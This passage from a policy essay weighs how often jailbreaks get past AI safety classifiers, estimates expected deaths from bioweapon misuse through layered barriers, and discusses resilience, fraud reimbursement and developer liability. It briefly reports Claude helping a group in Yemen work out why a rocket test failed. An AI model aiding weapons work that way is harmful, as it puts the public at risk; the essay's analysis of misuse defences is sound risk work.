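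The 99% figure is a fair one to use. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for Fable's new classifier, but only against a jailbreak that Anthropic already knew about. To reduce the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to 1%, a defence would have to stop about 99.999% of them.

One reply is that a jailbreak is only the beginning of a weapons project. The misuser also needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and time, and must avoid attracting attention. Suppose that only one in ten of those who get past the model has the skill, that DNA suppliers catch nine in ten of the rest, and that the police stop half of those who remain. The expected number of completed attacks is then

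10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The expected number of deaths falls from 50,000 to 250. The number of serious attempts is probably also far below 1,000, since many more people want to steal money than to cause an epidemic. With ten attempts, the same assumptions give 2.5 expected deaths.

These probabilities are invented, and the weakest assumption in the calculation is that the barriers are independent. A trained biologist is more likely both to have the laboratory skill and to know which suppliers do not screen. A capable model may also help with several barriers, as Claude did when the group in Yemen came back to ask why its rocket test had failed. Even so, the reply is right that the model is one barrier among several, which is a reason to spend money on the others. That does not make the remaining risk acceptable, because an expected 250 deaths here means a 5% chance of losing 5,000 people,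 and deaths, unlike lost data, cannot be reversed.

Another response is to make society better able to withstand misuse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on keeping the models from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risks. They have a stake in that claim, since they were announcing a research organisation that will work on resilience, but their expectation about availability is consistent with the short lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

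They also argue that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace of AI's effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise compares AI with electricity and the internet. That view complicates the case for resilience, because resilience also requires organisational change. Hospitals have to install patches, suppliers have to screen orders, and councils have to test their backups, while a criminal gang of five can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. If organisations do set the pace, defenders may adapt more slowly than attackers. Nouri's proposals for small utilities, schools and local governments, such as ready-tested tools and public support, are aimed at the places where adapting would take longest.

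The case for tolerating some failures is strongest for fraud and routine hacking, and the objection is strongest for biological weapons. Attacks on power grids and hospitals lie in between, since most are recoverable but the worst could kill. The loss also falls on different people:

| Harm | What can limit the damage | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Payment checks and reimbursement | The victim, unless a bank has to pay |
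| Ransomware | Segmentation and backups | The organisation and the people who rely on it |
| Theft of personal records | Limits on access before the theft, little afterwards | The people in the records |
| Biological attack | DNA screening beforehand, medical care afterwards | The public |

A bank can bear a loss of £10,000, but the same sum may be a pensioner's life savings, so whether society can tolerate fraud depends partly on who pays. Since October 2024 Britain's payments regulator has required banks to reimburse most people tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sender's and recipient's banks sharing the cost. By Anderson's reasoning this should make the banks more careful, but an AI developer pays nothing under the scheme even if its model wrote the fraudulent letter.

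Liability could give developers a similar motive to prevent fraud, if courts could establish which model a fraudster had used. It would work poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Withholding a model until its safeguards are good enough protects people from those harms, which later compensation cannot do.
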